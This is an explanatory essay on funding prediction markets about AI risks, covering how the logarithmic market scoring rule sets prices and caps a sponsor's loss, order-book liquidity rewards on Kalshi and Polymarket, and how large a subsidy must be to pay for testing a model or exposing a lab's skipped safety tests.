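# Paying for information about AI risks through subsidized prediction markets

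## What a sponsor would be paying for

In a prediction market, people trade on whether something will happen. They usually trade event contracts, each of which pays a fixed sum, here $1, if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. The two largest venues are Kalshi, an exchange that the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees, and Polymarket, which runs an international market that the CFTC does not oversee and a smaller one for Americans that it does. Most of the trading on them is about sport.

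Some economists and AI safety writers want to use subsidized prediction markets to learn about AI. A sponsor, meaning a person or organization that wants information rather than a trading profit, would put money into a market on an AI question and expect to lose it to traders who know more than the public does. Whether this is worth the money depends on what the sponsor wants to know and who already knows it.

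### Reading a price as a probability

Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months* (2026) gives the standard interpretation of a contract's price, in which 40 cents means a 40% chance of the event. This interpretation assumes that traders seek profit. A trader who thinks the chance is 60% expects to get 60 cents back on a contract that costs 40, so she buys, which pushes the price up. A trader who thinks it is 25% sells, which pushes the price down. The price settles where neither wants to trade further.

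The economist Charles Manski objected that the market price need not equal the traders' average belief. Suppose 100 traders with equal budgets each stake everything on the side they favor, and the price settles at 40 cents. Each buyer puts up 40 cents per contract and each seller 60 cents, so the money balances when 40 people buy and 60 sell. The price reflects only that split. If the buyers put the chance at 45% and the sellers at 5%, the average belief is 21%. If the buyers are certain and the sellers say 39%, the average is 63%. Real traders rarely stake everything, however. In *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (2006), Wolfers and Zitzewitz derived conditions under which price and average belief are equal. Across a broad class of models, they found that the two were usually close, and that the gap depended mostly on how much traders dislike risk and how widely their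 beliefs differ.

Prices in real markets have other errors too. Bettors tend to overpay for unlikely outcomes, which economists call the favorite–longshot bias. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) cites an early analysis of more than 20,000 horse races in which bettors overestimated low chances of winning and underestimated high ones. The size of the error also changes over a contract's life. In *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, Moshrefi (2026) examined 23 million trades on Kalshi's sports contracts and found that prices matched actual frequencies almost perfectly in the middle of a contract's life but diverged sharply as expiry approached. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) compares Kalshi with Polymarket and reports that the match varies by subject, time horizon and trade size. A correction estimated from football contracts therefore may not work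 for AI contracts. This is a problem for a sponsor because contracts on AI dangers will often trade at a few cents, where the bias tends to be worst, and there is no long record of settled AI contracts from which to estimate a correction.

Distant dates cause a separate problem. At 4% interest, a guaranteed dollar in three years is worth about 89 cents today, so even a trader who is sure the event will happen won't pay more than that unless the exchange pays interest on her money.

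A few traders can also largely determine a market's price, so it should not be read as a poll. *A Handful of Bettors Are Setting the Odds on the 2026 Midterms* (Anti-Corruption Data Collective, 2026) reports that 1% of wallets controlled 68% of the midterm betting on Polymarket in August 2026. A price set by a few well-informed people is more useful to a sponsor than one set by thousands of people guessing, but the sponsor can't tell from the price alone which kind it is.

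### Why some questions attract no trading

Most exchanges use an order book, a list of the prices at which people are offering to buy or sell and the quantities they will trade. A trade happens when a new order matches one already on the list, so a trader can earn very little from what she knows if the list is nearly empty. For example, an engineer might know for certain that an event will happen when the book holds offers to sell only 200 contracts at 10 cents, each paying $1 if it does. She would spend $20 and collect $200, and the $180 profit would not cover an afternoon of her time, let alone research.

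Other traders also have little reason to post offers. If someone offers to sell at 10 cents on an obscure question, the person most likely to accept is one who knows more. *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* (Chen and Pennock, 2007) points out that posting an order in a thin market gives away information with little chance of benefit, and connects this to the no-trade theorems of economics. Roughly, these theorems hold that if everyone trades only to profit from information, and everyone knows this, then any offer to trade is a reason to refuse it. Markets overcome this problem when some participants have another motive. Sports fans bet for fun, and farmers sell crop futures to protect themselves against a fall in prices. Informed traders profit from these people, which is why *Comparing Prediction Market Structures, With an Application to Market Making* (2010) treats the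 supply of uninformed trading as the first problem for any prediction market, and a circular one, since traders only come to markets that already have traders.

Few people would bet on whether a lab finished its safety tests, either for fun or to insure against a loss, so somebody has to take the losing side on purpose. The usual tool is an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price to buyers and sellers, so that even a lone trader with relevant information can trade. Its most common pricing formula, the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), limits what the sponsor can lose. Chen and Pennock describe the market maker's loss as the cost of gathering information, and in that sense the sponsor pays for a forecast.

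### What people trade on now

Prediction markets have grown without any such sponsor. *Prediction markets' trading volume doubled between May and July* (Radde, 2026) reports that combined monthly volume on Kalshi and Polymarket rose from $26 billion in May 2026 to $53 billion in July. These figures count every contract at its $1 face value, whatever the buyer paid, so they overstate the cash at stake.

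Very little prediction market trading concerns AI. Pew Research Center found that, from July 2024 to early May 2026, sport made up 80% of volume on Kalshi and 39% on Polymarket, cryptocurrency 7% and 20%, and politics 4% and 32%. All other subjects, including the weather and the wording of politicians' speeches, made up about a tenth of trading on each platform. The pattern held in the autumn, when Grigera Naón (2026) reported in *How Novig became the third biggest prediction market site* that sport drives more than 80% of prediction market trading. Kalshi traded $729 million in politics and election contracts on the day of the midterms, but elections made up less than 0.5% of its volume on most other days of the year.

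Even within a popular subject, a small share of markets gets most of the trading. Radde's *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (2026) reports $2.7 billion of trading across some 34,000 midterm markets by November 4, compared with $8.5 billion for the 2024 elections. *Midterm trading reached $2.7 billion on Kalshi and Polymarket, Pew finds* (2026), a news summary of the same study, adds that nearly half of the midterm markets had less than $1,000 of trading and that 1,087 accounted for 90% of the volume. If thousands of questions about American elections cannot attract $1,000 each, a question about one lab's testing schedule is unlikely to do better without a subsidy.

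The best count of AI markets comes from a 2026 essay in the magazine Asterisk by the head of a forecasting company, who sorted through the markets on both platforms up to March 2026. He found dozens on AI, with a combined volume of about $25 million. A single market on whether Judy Shelton would be nominated to chair the Federal Reserve had drawn $238 million. He also judged the AI markets too low in quality to inform decisions. For instance, Kalshi's contract on the week's best AI runs for only a few days and settles by a public vote among users of a comparison website.

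The same essay describes weekly contracts on COVID-19 case numbers and vaccination that Kalshi opened in 2021, much the kind of market academics had been asking for. They averaged $8,000 in volume. One contract, on whether German cases would pass 35,000 in the last week of December, stood at 3% a week before the Omicron variant hit, and cases did pass that number. One miss proves little about a 3% forecast, but the author counts several, and no hospital system or disease agency seems to have used the prices. He concludes that open markets can follow a risk once it is in the news, but he has not seen them detect one, because a story must already be big before enough people will trade on it. A sponsor interested in AI dangers presumably wants to detect them before they are in the news.

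### The case for paying

The plainest argument for subsidies is in a short post on the forum LessWrong, *How valuable are prediction markets for wake up / transparency?* It argues that prediction markets could keep the public and policymakers aware of what is happening inside AI labs, because they combine public information and draw private information out of insiders. The post gives one example of market prices mattering politically, the replacement of Joe Biden as a presidential candidate in 2024, and suggests subsidizing the markets that seem most important.

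The post also lists five doubts. Some of the leaked information may itself be dangerous. People inside a lab may change their behavior for the worse if they expect a leak. It is unclear how to price contracts when traders give real weight to human extinction, the seizure of their assets or wild interest rates. The markets may lack liquidity. And lab staff, with better information and better trading software, may get richer at everyone else's expense. The post answers none of these doubts. A subsidy helps only with liquidity, and it may well make the last problem worse, since insiders would be winning the sponsor's money.

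Economists have made a related case with different aims. *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts*, a 2026 essay, calls on AI labs, large technology companies and philanthropic donors to fund markets on employment, wages and AI capabilities. People trade to speculate or to hedge, and the essay argues that neither motive is yet strong enough to sustain these markets. Firms have shown little demand for insurance against AI's effect on jobs, and speculators dislike waiting years for their money. The essay says a funder could start such a market either by staking capital on both sides of the contract and bearing the risk, or by paying other people to post orders that improve the order book. The economists say they do not know how much money this would take.

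Andrey Fradkin of Boston University and Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago have requested a grant on the funding site Manifund to find that out. They ask for $250,000 for a four-month design study, with none of the money going to traders, and estimate that the full project would cost around $10 million. They say it could fail if, among other reasons, too few people take part despite the incentives, or traders cannot forecast the economy better than existing methods do. They are also considering a rule that would bar employees of frontier AI companies from trading, whereas the LessWrong post counts on those employees taking part.

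### Three kinds of information

The disagreement over employees makes sense once one separates the things a sponsor might want to know.

Some facts are already known inside a lab, such as the result of an internal test or the decision to skip one. For these, the sponsor is paying for disclosure. *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets* (2016) explains why disclosure is hard even within a single firm. An employee may hesitate to bet against her own team for fear of insulting colleagues or angering management, which makes prices too optimistic. If she bets in a public market, she may also be breaking a duty to her employer. Asterisk mentions that OpenAI fired an employee in 2026 for trading on prediction markets. The section on lab employees covers this kind of information and whistleblower rewards, which are another way to buy it.

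Other facts are unknown to the public, but any outsider who pays for tests can discover them. A security researcher with ordinary access to a model can test whether it can break into a network, though this takes computing and labor. She will do so for a trading profit only if the profit exceeds the cost of both, so the sections on the size of the subsidy and on how market profits compare with bounties matter most here.

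The remaining kind is a pooled judgement about the future, where nobody knows the answer and the sponsor wants the best combination of many partial views. Fradkin and Karger's project is mostly of this kind, as are contracts on catastrophes and many of the past markets discussed in later sections. This is also where the alternatives to a market are cheapest. In a comment on the economists' essay, an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus pointed to its tournament on AI and jobs, which gets forecasts through a $35,000 prize pool and a team of paid professionals. The sections on pricing, contract wording and the law apply to all three kinds.

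### Two contracts and $100,000

Two invented contracts will serve as examples throughout. In each case the sponsor has $100,000 to spend.

The capability contract pays $1 if an independent evaluator reports, by a set date, that a named model has completed a defined network-attack exercise unaided. All three kinds of information can help predict whether it will pay. The lab's staff may have run a similar exercise before release, an outsider can try the exercise once the model is public, and before the model exists traders can rely only on judgement.

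The practice contract pays $1 if a named lab is found, by a set date, to have released a model before finishing the safety tests it had promised. Outside testing hardly helps, because no experiment on the model shows what the lab's staff did in the week before release. Only a small number of employees know that. The contract also pays on a finding, not on the conduct itself. Suppose traders think it 50% likely that the lab cut its tests short, and 20% likely that anyone would establish this in time if it had. Leaving mistaken findings aside, the contract should then trade near 10 cents, and a sponsor who reads that price as the chance of a broken promise will underestimate the chance by a factor of five.

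## How the market maker sets prices and caps the sponsor's loss

Long before prediction markets existed, statisticians had formulas for paying one person to state an honest probability. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, built the LMSR from one of these formulas. The LMSR's prices and its limit on the sponsor's loss both follow from that formula.

### Paying one forecaster to be honest

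Suppose a sponsor wants to pay a security researcher to forecast how likely a model is to complete the network-attack exercise, with more pay for a more accurate forecast. A simple scheme would pay her $100 times the probability she gave to the actual outcome. If she believes the probability is 60% and reports 60%, she expects to earn 0.6 × $60 + 0.4 × $40 = $52. If she reports 100%, she expects to earn 0.6 × $100 = $60, so she has an incentive to exaggerate.

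A proper scoring rule is a payment formula under which she expects the most by reporting what she believes. The logarithmic rule, which dates from 1952, pays

a + b ln r

where r is the probability she gave to the outcome that occurred, b sets the size of the stakes, and a is a constant large enough to make taking part worthwhile. If she believes the chance of yes is p and reports r, her expected payment is a + b[p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r)]. The slope of this expression in r is b[p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r)], which is positive when r is below p and negative when r is above it. Her best report is therefore r = p.

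This result assumes that she wants to maximize expected money and has no other stake in the outcome. A lab employee who owns shares in the lab has such a stake. Hanson notes in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (2007) that scoring rules have nonetheless worked well in practice, for example in weather and economic forecasting.

### Letting many people share one rule

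Scoring rules are harder to use when a sponsor asks several people, because the sponsor has to pay each of them and then merge their different answers into one. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) describes the research on merging opinions as mostly discouraging. Ordinary markets merge opinions well, but only if they attract enough trading.

Hanson's solution was to let people use the same scoring rule in turn. Anyone may replace the current forecast with her own and collect what the rule pays for it, provided she also pays what the rule awards to the forecast she replaced. The constant a cancels out. A trader who moves the probability from p to p′ receives

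b ln(p′/p) if the event happens, and
b ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it does not.

One of these amounts is always negative, so she has to deposit what she could lose. Somebody else chose p and she cannot change it, so her best p′ is still the probability she believes. If she agrees with the current forecast, she leaves it alone and gets nothing. In effect, the sponsor pays for improvements on the last price.

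Hanson shows that the sponsor's cost depends only on the first and last prices, not on how many trades happen in between. Suppose b is $10,000, and one trader moves the price from 5% to 30% and a second moves it from 30% to 60%. If the event happens, the first collects $17,900 and the second $6,900. The total of $24,800 is what a single trader would have collected for the whole move.

The honesty result covers a trader who acts once. A trader who can come back later may do better by waiting, or by first pushing the price the wrong way. *Who Aggregates Information?* (Zang, Andrade and Nakajima, 2026) cites earlier work showing that traders may do either against this kind of market maker. These tactics should matter most when only a few people know the answer, because a trader with many informed rivals risks losing the profit to them if she waits.

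### From scores to contracts

Traders on an exchange buy and sell contracts and never see a scoring rule. The two systems are equivalent, however, and *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* gives the translation. Let qᵢ be the number of contracts on outcome i that traders hold, and let C(q) be a running total of the money they have paid. If outcome i occurs, traders collect $1 on each of the qᵢ contracts, so they are ahead by qᵢ − C. For the contracts to pay what the logarithmic rule would, this must equal b ln pᵢ, which means that

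pᵢ = exp((qᵢ − C)/b).

The probabilities of all the outcomes must sum to 1. Imposing that and solving for C gives the cost function and the price formula of the LMSR:

C(q) = b ln(Σ exp(qᵢ/b))

pᵢ = exp(qᵢ/b) / Σ exp(qⱼ/b)

A trader who changes the quantities from q to q′ pays the market maker C(q′) − C(q). If this is negative, the market maker pays her. For a very small purchase, she pays the price pᵢ per contract. Larger purchases cost more per contract, because each contract bought raises the price of the next.

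For a yes/no contract, Zang and colleagues give a more convenient version. If the market opened at p and traders have since bought s more yes contracts than they have sold, the price is

p·exp(s/b) / (p·exp(s/b) + 1 − p).

Put another way, buying s contracts multiplies the odds of yes by exp(s/b).

### The loss cap

The sponsor loses whatever the traders win. If the event happens, the sponsor loses b ln(final price/opening price). The final price can't exceed 1, so this loss can't exceed b ln(1/opening price). If the event doesn't happen, the same reasoning limits the loss to b ln(1/(1 − opening price)).

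When the market opens at 50%, both limits equal b ln 2, or about 0.69b. When it opens anywhere else, the limit is larger for the less likely outcome, so the loss cap is b ln(1/p), where p is that outcome's opening price. With n outcomes that all open at the same price, the cap is b ln n. The sponsor always loses less than the cap, because no finite purchase can move the price to 1.

The sponsor chooses b and the opening price, so it knows the cap before anyone trades. Other formulas of this type also fix the cap in advance. *Adaptive Liquidity in Prediction Markets via Online Learning* (2026) gives a general theorem that the worst possible loss depends on the cost function and the opening position, whatever trades follow.

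### The capability contract, step by step

The sponsor has $100,000 to risk on whether the named model will complete the exercise, and it thinks the chance is 5%. It sets the cap equal to its budget:

$100,000 = b ln(1/0.05) = b × 2.996, so b is about $33,400.

Now a researcher runs her own tests and concludes that the chance is 60%. The odds of yes are 1 to 19 at the opening price and 3 to 2 at hers, which is 28.5 times higher. To multiply the odds by 28.5 she must buy

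b ln 28.5 = 33,400 × 3.35, or about 111,800 contracts.

Dudík, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Log-time Prediction Markets for Interval Securities*, give the cost of s contracts at price p as b ln(1 − p + p·exp(s/b)). Here exp(s/b) is 28.5, so she pays

b ln(0.95 + 0.05 × 28.5) = b ln 2.375, or about $28,900.

That is an average of 26 cents per contract. If the model completes the exercise, she collects $111,800 and is ahead by $82,900. If it does not, she loses her $28,900. The scoring rule gives the same two amounts directly, as b ln(0.60/0.05) and b ln(0.40/0.95). If 60% is the right probability, her expected gain is

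0.6 × $82,900 − 0.4 × $28,900, or about $38,200.

If the event happens, another $17,100 of the sponsor's money remains for anyone who can move the price from 60% towards certainty.

The engineer in the earlier order-book example could make only $180 from knowing the answer. The LMSR pays hundreds of times more for weaker knowledge. The next section discusses whether this covers the cost of the researcher's tests.

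### Why the opening price matters

The cap grows as the opening price nears zero because the market maker sells many contracts at very low prices as the price rises. Suppose the sponsor keeps b at $33,400 but opens at 0.5% instead of 5%. Before the price reaches 5%, traders can buy 78,400 contracts for about $1,500 in total. If the event happens, each of those contracts pays $1, so the cap rises by $76,900. Every further tenfold cut in the opening price adds the same amount, so the cap has no upper limit. Dudík and colleagues list this as one of the LMSR's two main limitations for markets that let traders define very unlikely outcomes.

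A sponsor with a fixed budget has to lower b instead. The table shows what a $100,000 cap buys at several opening prices. The 10% row would suit the practice contract. The last column assumes that the opening price is correct on average and that traders eventually learn the answer for certain.

| Opening price | b | Cost to a trader of raising the price by 5 points | Most the sponsor can lose if the answer is no | Sponsor's average loss |
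|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $144,300 | $15,200 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 20% | $62,100 | $4,000 | $13,900 | $31,100 |
| 10% | $43,400 | $2,500 | $4,600 | $14,100 |
| 5% | $33,400 | $1,800 | $1,700 | $6,600 |
| 1% | $21,700 | $1,100 | $200 | $1,200 |

Hanson shows that a sponsor minimizes its expected cost by opening the market at its own belief. Opening at 50% allows the largest b for a given cap, but if the sponsor already believes that the chance is 5%, the first trader who shares that belief will sell until the price gets there. With a $100,000 cap, she can expect to make about $71,400 without telling the sponsor anything new. The sponsor should therefore do some cheap research before the market opens, such as asking a few forecasters.

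### When the sponsor loses little or nothing

The sponsor loses the full capped amount only in the worst case, and it loses far less in several ordinary outcomes. If nobody trades, the sponsor gets its money back. If the price rises to 60% and later returns to 5%, the sponsor loses nothing, because the traders have only won money from each other. If the price ends at 60% and the event does not happen, the sponsor makes $28,900.

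That last case may still be bad for the sponsor, which may have acted on the 60% forecast. It also doesn't show that the traders were wrong, because events with a 60% chance fail to happen 40% of the time. But a sponsor that made money across many contracts would have reason to think that traders were making its forecasts worse.

For the capability contract, the average loss of $6,600 in the table comes from a 5% chance of losing $100,000 and a 95% chance of losing $1,700. Hanson's general formula for the average loss is b times the entropy of the opening probabilities, a standard measure of their uncertainty. The sponsor must still set aside the full $100,000 until the contract resolves. Judged from the opening price, $6,600 is also the most that traders as a group can expect to win, so a large cap can still provide only a small reward for investigating an unlikely danger.

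### What b trades off

Raising b lets informed traders earn more, but it also makes the price harder to move. Suppose an engineer is certain that the model will complete the exercise and has $5,000 to spend. With b at $33,400, her money takes the price from 5% to 18%, and she makes $43,200. If the sponsor had cut its cap to $10,000, b would be about $3,340, and the same $5,000 would take the price to 79% but earn her only $9,200. The larger subsidy gives her a much better reason to trade, but the public sees a price of 18% when she knows the answer is yes.

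If b is small, however, people who know nothing can move the price too. Someone who spent $500 on a hunch would raise the price from 5% to 18% in the smaller market, but only to 6.4% in the larger one. *Bootstrapping Liquidity in BTC-Denominated Prediction Markets* (2025) names this sensitivity to b as one reason the LMSR is hard to use on consumer platforms, where users create markets of very different sizes and no single b can suit them all.

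*A Decomposition of Forecast Error in Prediction Markets* (Dudík, Rogers and colleagues, 2017) analyzes this trade-off mathematically by splitting the gap between the market price and the true probability into three parts. Sampling error comes from each trader having only a rough idea of the truth, and it shrinks as more traders take part. Market-maker bias arises because traders dislike risk and stop buying before the price reaches their belief. When b is small, this bias grows roughly in proportion to b. Convergence error arises because the price is still moving when someone reads it, and it shrinks faster with each trade when b is larger. With a small b, each trader moves the price most of the way to her own belief, so the price takes many trades to settle at a compromise.

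Their model assumes a fixed group of traders who keep returning to the market. An AI contract may have only a handful of informed traders, and some may trade only once. Sampling error then stays large whatever the sponsor does, and the price may never settle. Dudík and colleagues also say that the effect of b is hard to estimate in advance, so market operators usually choose it by simulation. For the practice contract, a sponsor could at least estimate how much cash a lab employee is likely to have available and check how far that sum would move the price.

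### Other pricing formulas

Chen and Pennock describe a family of market makers that includes the LMSR. Each has a utility function, which assigns a value to each amount of money it might have, and trades only at prices that keep its expected utility constant. A negative exponential function gives the LMSR. A logarithmic function gives a market maker whose loss can't exceed its starting wealth, because the logarithm falls without limit as wealth approaches zero. The cap on its loss is therefore the same whether the market opens at 5% or 0.01%, which removes the LMSR's problem with rare events.

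This protection involves a tradeoff. Chen and Pennock proved that, among symmetric designs that open at even odds with the same loss cap, none can make prices harder to move than another does at every price level. Prices are harder to move near 50% under the LMSR and near 0% and 100% under the logarithmic-utility design.

Many consumer platforms have preferred a constant-product market maker, which holds yes and no contracts and sets prices so that the number of yes contracts times the number of no contracts stays constant. Its rules are easier for traders to follow, but for a given size of pool, lowering the opening price raises its cap on the sponsor's loss by a larger factor than it raises the LMSR's. Opening at 0.5% instead of 5% multiplies the constant-product cap by 3.2 and the LMSR cap by 1.8.

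A newer paper, *Uniform-Loss Automated Market Making for Prediction Markets* (Moallemi, Robinson and Zhu, 2026), considers where the subsidy goes as well as how large it is. It designs market makers that lose money to informed traders at the same proportional rate at every price. The rate is a share of the pool's current value, so the loss in dollars still varies. The right formula depends on how the probability tends to move. The paper derives one formula for events decided by a running margin, such as the score in a match. If evidence builds up as in repeated Bayesian updating, the uniform design is the constant-product market maker.

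The next table applies four designs to the capability contract. Each opens at 5% and can lose at most $100,000. The uniform-loss row uses the running-margin formula.

| Design | Trader's gain on yes after moving the price to 60% | Trader's loss on no after the same move | Sponsor's loss if the price falls to 1% and the answer is no |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMSR | $82,900 | $28,900 | $1,400 |
| Logarithmic utility | $95,900 | $18,200 | $7,900 |
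| Constant product | $81,300 | $22,800 | $3,000 |
| Uniform loss | $82,900 | $31,100 | $1,100 |

The LMSR and the uniform-loss design are nearly the same here. Under the logarithmic-utility design, the researcher earns more and risks less of her money, but the sponsor pays much more to learn that an unlikely event is even less likely. A sponsor that mainly wants warnings would get little for the extra money.

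The uniform-loss mathematics assumes that the probability moves smoothly. But an AI contract's price may jump after a single event, such as a model's release or an evaluator's report, so the sponsor may not lose money at an even rate. Moallemi and colleagues add that a sponsor may prefer an uneven design if some prices matter more to its decisions. For example, a sponsor that would act once the probability of danger passed 20% could put more of the subsidy around that price.

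Moallemi and colleagues' work on timing may be more useful for AI. They show how to change a market's depth over its life so that expected losses follow a chosen schedule. In their running-margin example, the sponsor must halve the depth by the time a quarter of the contract's life remains to keep the rate of loss constant. A sponsor could also spend more of the subsidy early. Otherwise, someone who sees the evaluator's report an hour before publication could collect most of the subsidy for news that is about to be public.

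The LMSR has an advantage over other rules when a sponsor has several related questions. A trader might want to bet that the model will complete the exercise if the lab releases it by June, without taking a view on the release. Hanson proved that under the logarithmic rule such a bet leaves the probability of release unchanged, and that no other rule does this when there are three or more outcomes. For a given b, one market covering every combination of answers also has a maximum expected cost no higher than that of separate markets for each question, although the computation can become very hard.

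Exchanges that run a separate order book for each outcome have more trouble keeping related prices consistent. Zang and colleagues reconstructed 16,036 events on Polymarket with between two and ten outcomes. A set of one contract on each outcome always pays $1 in total, but the set cost more to buy in events with more outcomes. Their estimate implies that a set costs about 10 cents more with ten outcomes than with two, and that nearly all of the difference comes from the markup on each book.

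### Paying people to post orders

The large exchanges use order books, so the easiest way to subsidize a market on them is to pay the people who post orders. TradeInformer's *What are Sponsor Rewards on Polymarket and how do they work?* describes a program that lets anyone add to these payments on a chosen contract. For example, a deposit of $1,000 with a limit of $100 per day lasts ten days. The sponsor gets nothing back. TradeInformer suggests that the most obvious sponsor is a trader who already has a large position in a contract and wants more trading in it.

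Polymarket's *Liquidity Rewards* describes how the exchange divides its own rewards. The exchange samples the order book once a minute and scores each order by its size and its distance from the midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell. If the maximum distance is 3 cents, an order 1 cent away earns 44% of full credit per contract, and one 2 cents away earns 11%. When the midpoint is below 10 cents or above 90 cents, a trader must post orders to both buy and sell to earn anything. This rule would apply to the capability contract at 5 cents, so a trader could not collect rewards just by offering to buy at 4 cents.

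Kalshi's similar scheme, the *Liquidity Incentive Program*, pays between $1 and $1,000 per market per day for posted orders, whether or not anyone accepts them. It checks the order book every second and reduces the payout for any time when either side has fewer than a set number of contracts. In Kalshi's *Liquidity Provider Program*, professional firms bid in an auction by naming the smallest payment they would accept for meeting set requirements. That program's 2026 list includes contracts on weather, commodities, cryptocurrency and music streams, but none on AI.

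Order payments reward traders for keeping orders available, whether or not anyone learns anything. A $100,000 budget spread over a year pays $274 per day, and all of it is spent if traders qualify for the rewards every day. The LMSR would lose $6,600 on average if the 5% opening price were right, and would lose heavily only if traders raised the price of an unlikely event that then happened.

Human market makers can also protect themselves in ways that defeat the subsidy's purpose. Someone who offers 10,000 contracts at 6 cents loses $9,400 if a lab employee who knows the answer buys them all, which is more than the sponsor pays in a month. In the model that Zang and colleagues analyze, market makers on an order book avoid such losses by posting prices outside the range where news could move the probability. Informed traders then find nothing worth buying there and go to the LMSR instead.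 Real market makers can also cancel their orders, which the model doesn't allow, but an informed trader can't profit from a canceled order either.

Evidence from real order books fits part of this account. Zang and colleagues studied 738,393 trades in Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contracts and found that regular market makers earned 91.4% of their profit by holding the underpriced side until contracts settled. They also cite research showing that market makers sharply reduce their orders just before one of these contracts closes if the result is still in doubt. None of these markets had an automated market maker alongside the order book, so we can't tell from the data where informed traders would have traded. A contract about a lab's safety tests would also have few of the gamblers whose losses pay these market makers.

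*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) concludes that an automated market maker is worth its cost when there are few people to trade with, and that an order book works better once enough traders have arrived. Polymarket began with an automated market maker and later switched to an order book. Contracts on AI dangers still have few traders, so the LMSR suits them better. A sponsor could also combine the two by running a program that posts the LMSR's prices as ordinary orders on an existing exchange. This would keep the loss cap and let other traders offer better prices. Such hybrids have existed since at least 2010, but Zang and colleagues say they have not scaled.

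## Setting a subsidy large enough to pay for investigation

In the capability contract above, a researcher with a positive test result expected to make $38,200 by trading on it. But she has to decide whether to pay for the test before she knows the result, and the 5% opening price implies that the test will usually show that the model can't complete the exercise.

### What a test is worth before anyone runs it

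Suppose the market opens at p₀ and the researcher agrees with that probability. Her test changes her belief to p, and she trades until the price is also p. Her expected profit is then

b[p ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))].

Before the test, she doesn't know p. She does know that its possible values, weighted by their chances, average to p₀, because otherwise she would already have a reason to change her mind. Averaging the expression over all the possible results gives

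expected profit = b[H(p₀) − average H(p)],

where H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) is the entropy of a yes/no question. The bracket is the information gain, or how far the test is expected to move the probability, measured in natural-logarithm units called nats. The liquidity parameter b is therefore the price that the sponsor pays for one nat.

Suppose the researcher's test has a 7.5% chance of coming out positive. A positive result would raise her probability to 60%, and a negative one would lower it to about 0.5%. With a $100,000 cap, she would expect to earn $38,200 after a positive result and $1,100 after a negative one, so before running the test she can expect only about $3,900.

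The practice contract pays even less for its size, because it depends on a finding. Suppose it opens at 10% with the same cap, so b is $43,400. Someone who knew for certain whether there would be a finding would expect to make $14,100. An investigator who learns only whether the lab cut its tests short would move the price to 20% or to zero, and would expect to make $3,300.

Wang and Yu (2026) show in *Proper Scoring Rules from Contracts to Markets* that similar reasoning applies to every proper scoring rule. An honest forecaster's expected payment, plotted against her belief, forms a curve that never bends downward. A test raises her expected payment by the difference between the curve's average height at the beliefs she might hold after the test and its height at her starting belief. A rule therefore pays for investigation only if its curve bends somewhere between those possible later beliefs.

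This link between accuracy and profit depends on the automated market maker. On an order book, a trader must choose how much to bet and accept the prices others offer. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) cites a leaderboard on which every AI agent lost money, although several had forecast better than the market. The paper also proves that a particular betting strategy turns better accuracy into expected profit, but only if the market has enough liquidity, which an obscure AI contract on an order book would lack.

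### Why rare dangers need a large cap

Now suppose the test settles the question. If a market with a $100,000 cap opens at 50%, the tester makes $100,000 whatever she finds. If it opens at 5%, she makes only $6,600 on average, because the test usually confirms what people already believed. The sponsor's average loss is the same amount.

If the perfect test costs $50,000, the sponsor must set b so that b × 0.199 nats is at least $50,000. The smallest such b is about $252,000, which caps the sponsor's loss at about $755,000. The table gives the same calculation for other opening prices, and the sponsor's average loss is $50,000 in every row.

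| Opening price | Information gain (nats) | b needed | Loss cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | $72,100 | $50,000 |
| 20% | 0.500 | $99,900 | $161,000 |
| 10% | 0.325 | $154,000 | $354,000 |
| 5% | 0.199 | $252,000 | $755,000 |
| 1% | 0.056 | $893,000 | $4.1 million |
| 0.1% | 0.008 | $6.3 million | $43.7 million |

For rare dangers, the cap is somewhat less than the cost of the test divided by the probability of the danger. The sponsor will probably get most of this money back but needs the whole sum at the start. If the danger has a 5% probability, a sponsor with $100,000 can pay for $6,600 of testing, which might cover some automated runs but not a serious evaluation.

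The tester also takes a large gamble. In the $755,000 market, she has a 95% chance of finding nothing and making $12,900 from trading, $37,100 less than her test cost. She breaks even on average only because she would make far more in the other 5% of cases. A firm that ran ten such tests on unrelated models would have a 60% chance of finding nothing and losing $371,000. Most researchers would want an expected trading profit well above $50,000 before accepting that risk, so the figures in the table are minimums.

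### Opening at an artificially high price

A sponsor that believes the chance is 5% might still open the market at 50%, because doing so pays much more for a test. With a $100,000 cap, however, early sellers who share the sponsor's belief can expect to take $71,400, as calculated earlier. That leaves $28,600 for a perfect test, compared with $6,600 if the market had opened at 5%.

To pay for the $50,000 test with a high opening price, the sponsor needs the same b of $252,000 but a cap of only $175,000. However, it loses the full $175,000 every time, with about $125,000 going to the early sellers. With an honest opening price, the sponsor needs a $755,000 cap but loses only $50,000 on average. A high opening price therefore suits a sponsor that can't raise a large reserve and is willing to pay three and a half times as much on average.

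It also relies on early sellers staking $580,000 of their own money to bring the price down from 50% to 5%. They lose that money if the danger is real, and it then helps to pay the tester, which is why the sponsor's own cap can be so small. If the sellers have less to stake, the price will stay above 5% and readers may mistake the sponsor's choice of opening price for a warning.

### Scoring rules designed to reward effort

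*Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2020) studies a simpler version of this problem, in which a sponsor pays a single forecaster who can choose whether to do costly research. It identifies the proper scoring rule that gives her the strongest incentive to do the research when every payment must lie between zero and a fixed maximum. For a yes/no question, the best rule is V-shaped. The forecaster in effect says whether the probability is above or below the starting estimate, and the sponsor rewards her if the outcome matches.

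With a 5% starting estimate and a $100,000 maximum, one such rule pays $100,000 for a correct "above" and $5,263 for a correct "below". A forecaster who does no research expects $5,000 whichever she says. A perfect test raises this to $10,000, so doing the research is worth $5,000. No rule within these limits can do better. Under the LMSR, research is worth slightly more, $6,600, because traders can lose their own money, so the LMSR is not the reason that investigating rare dangers is expensive.

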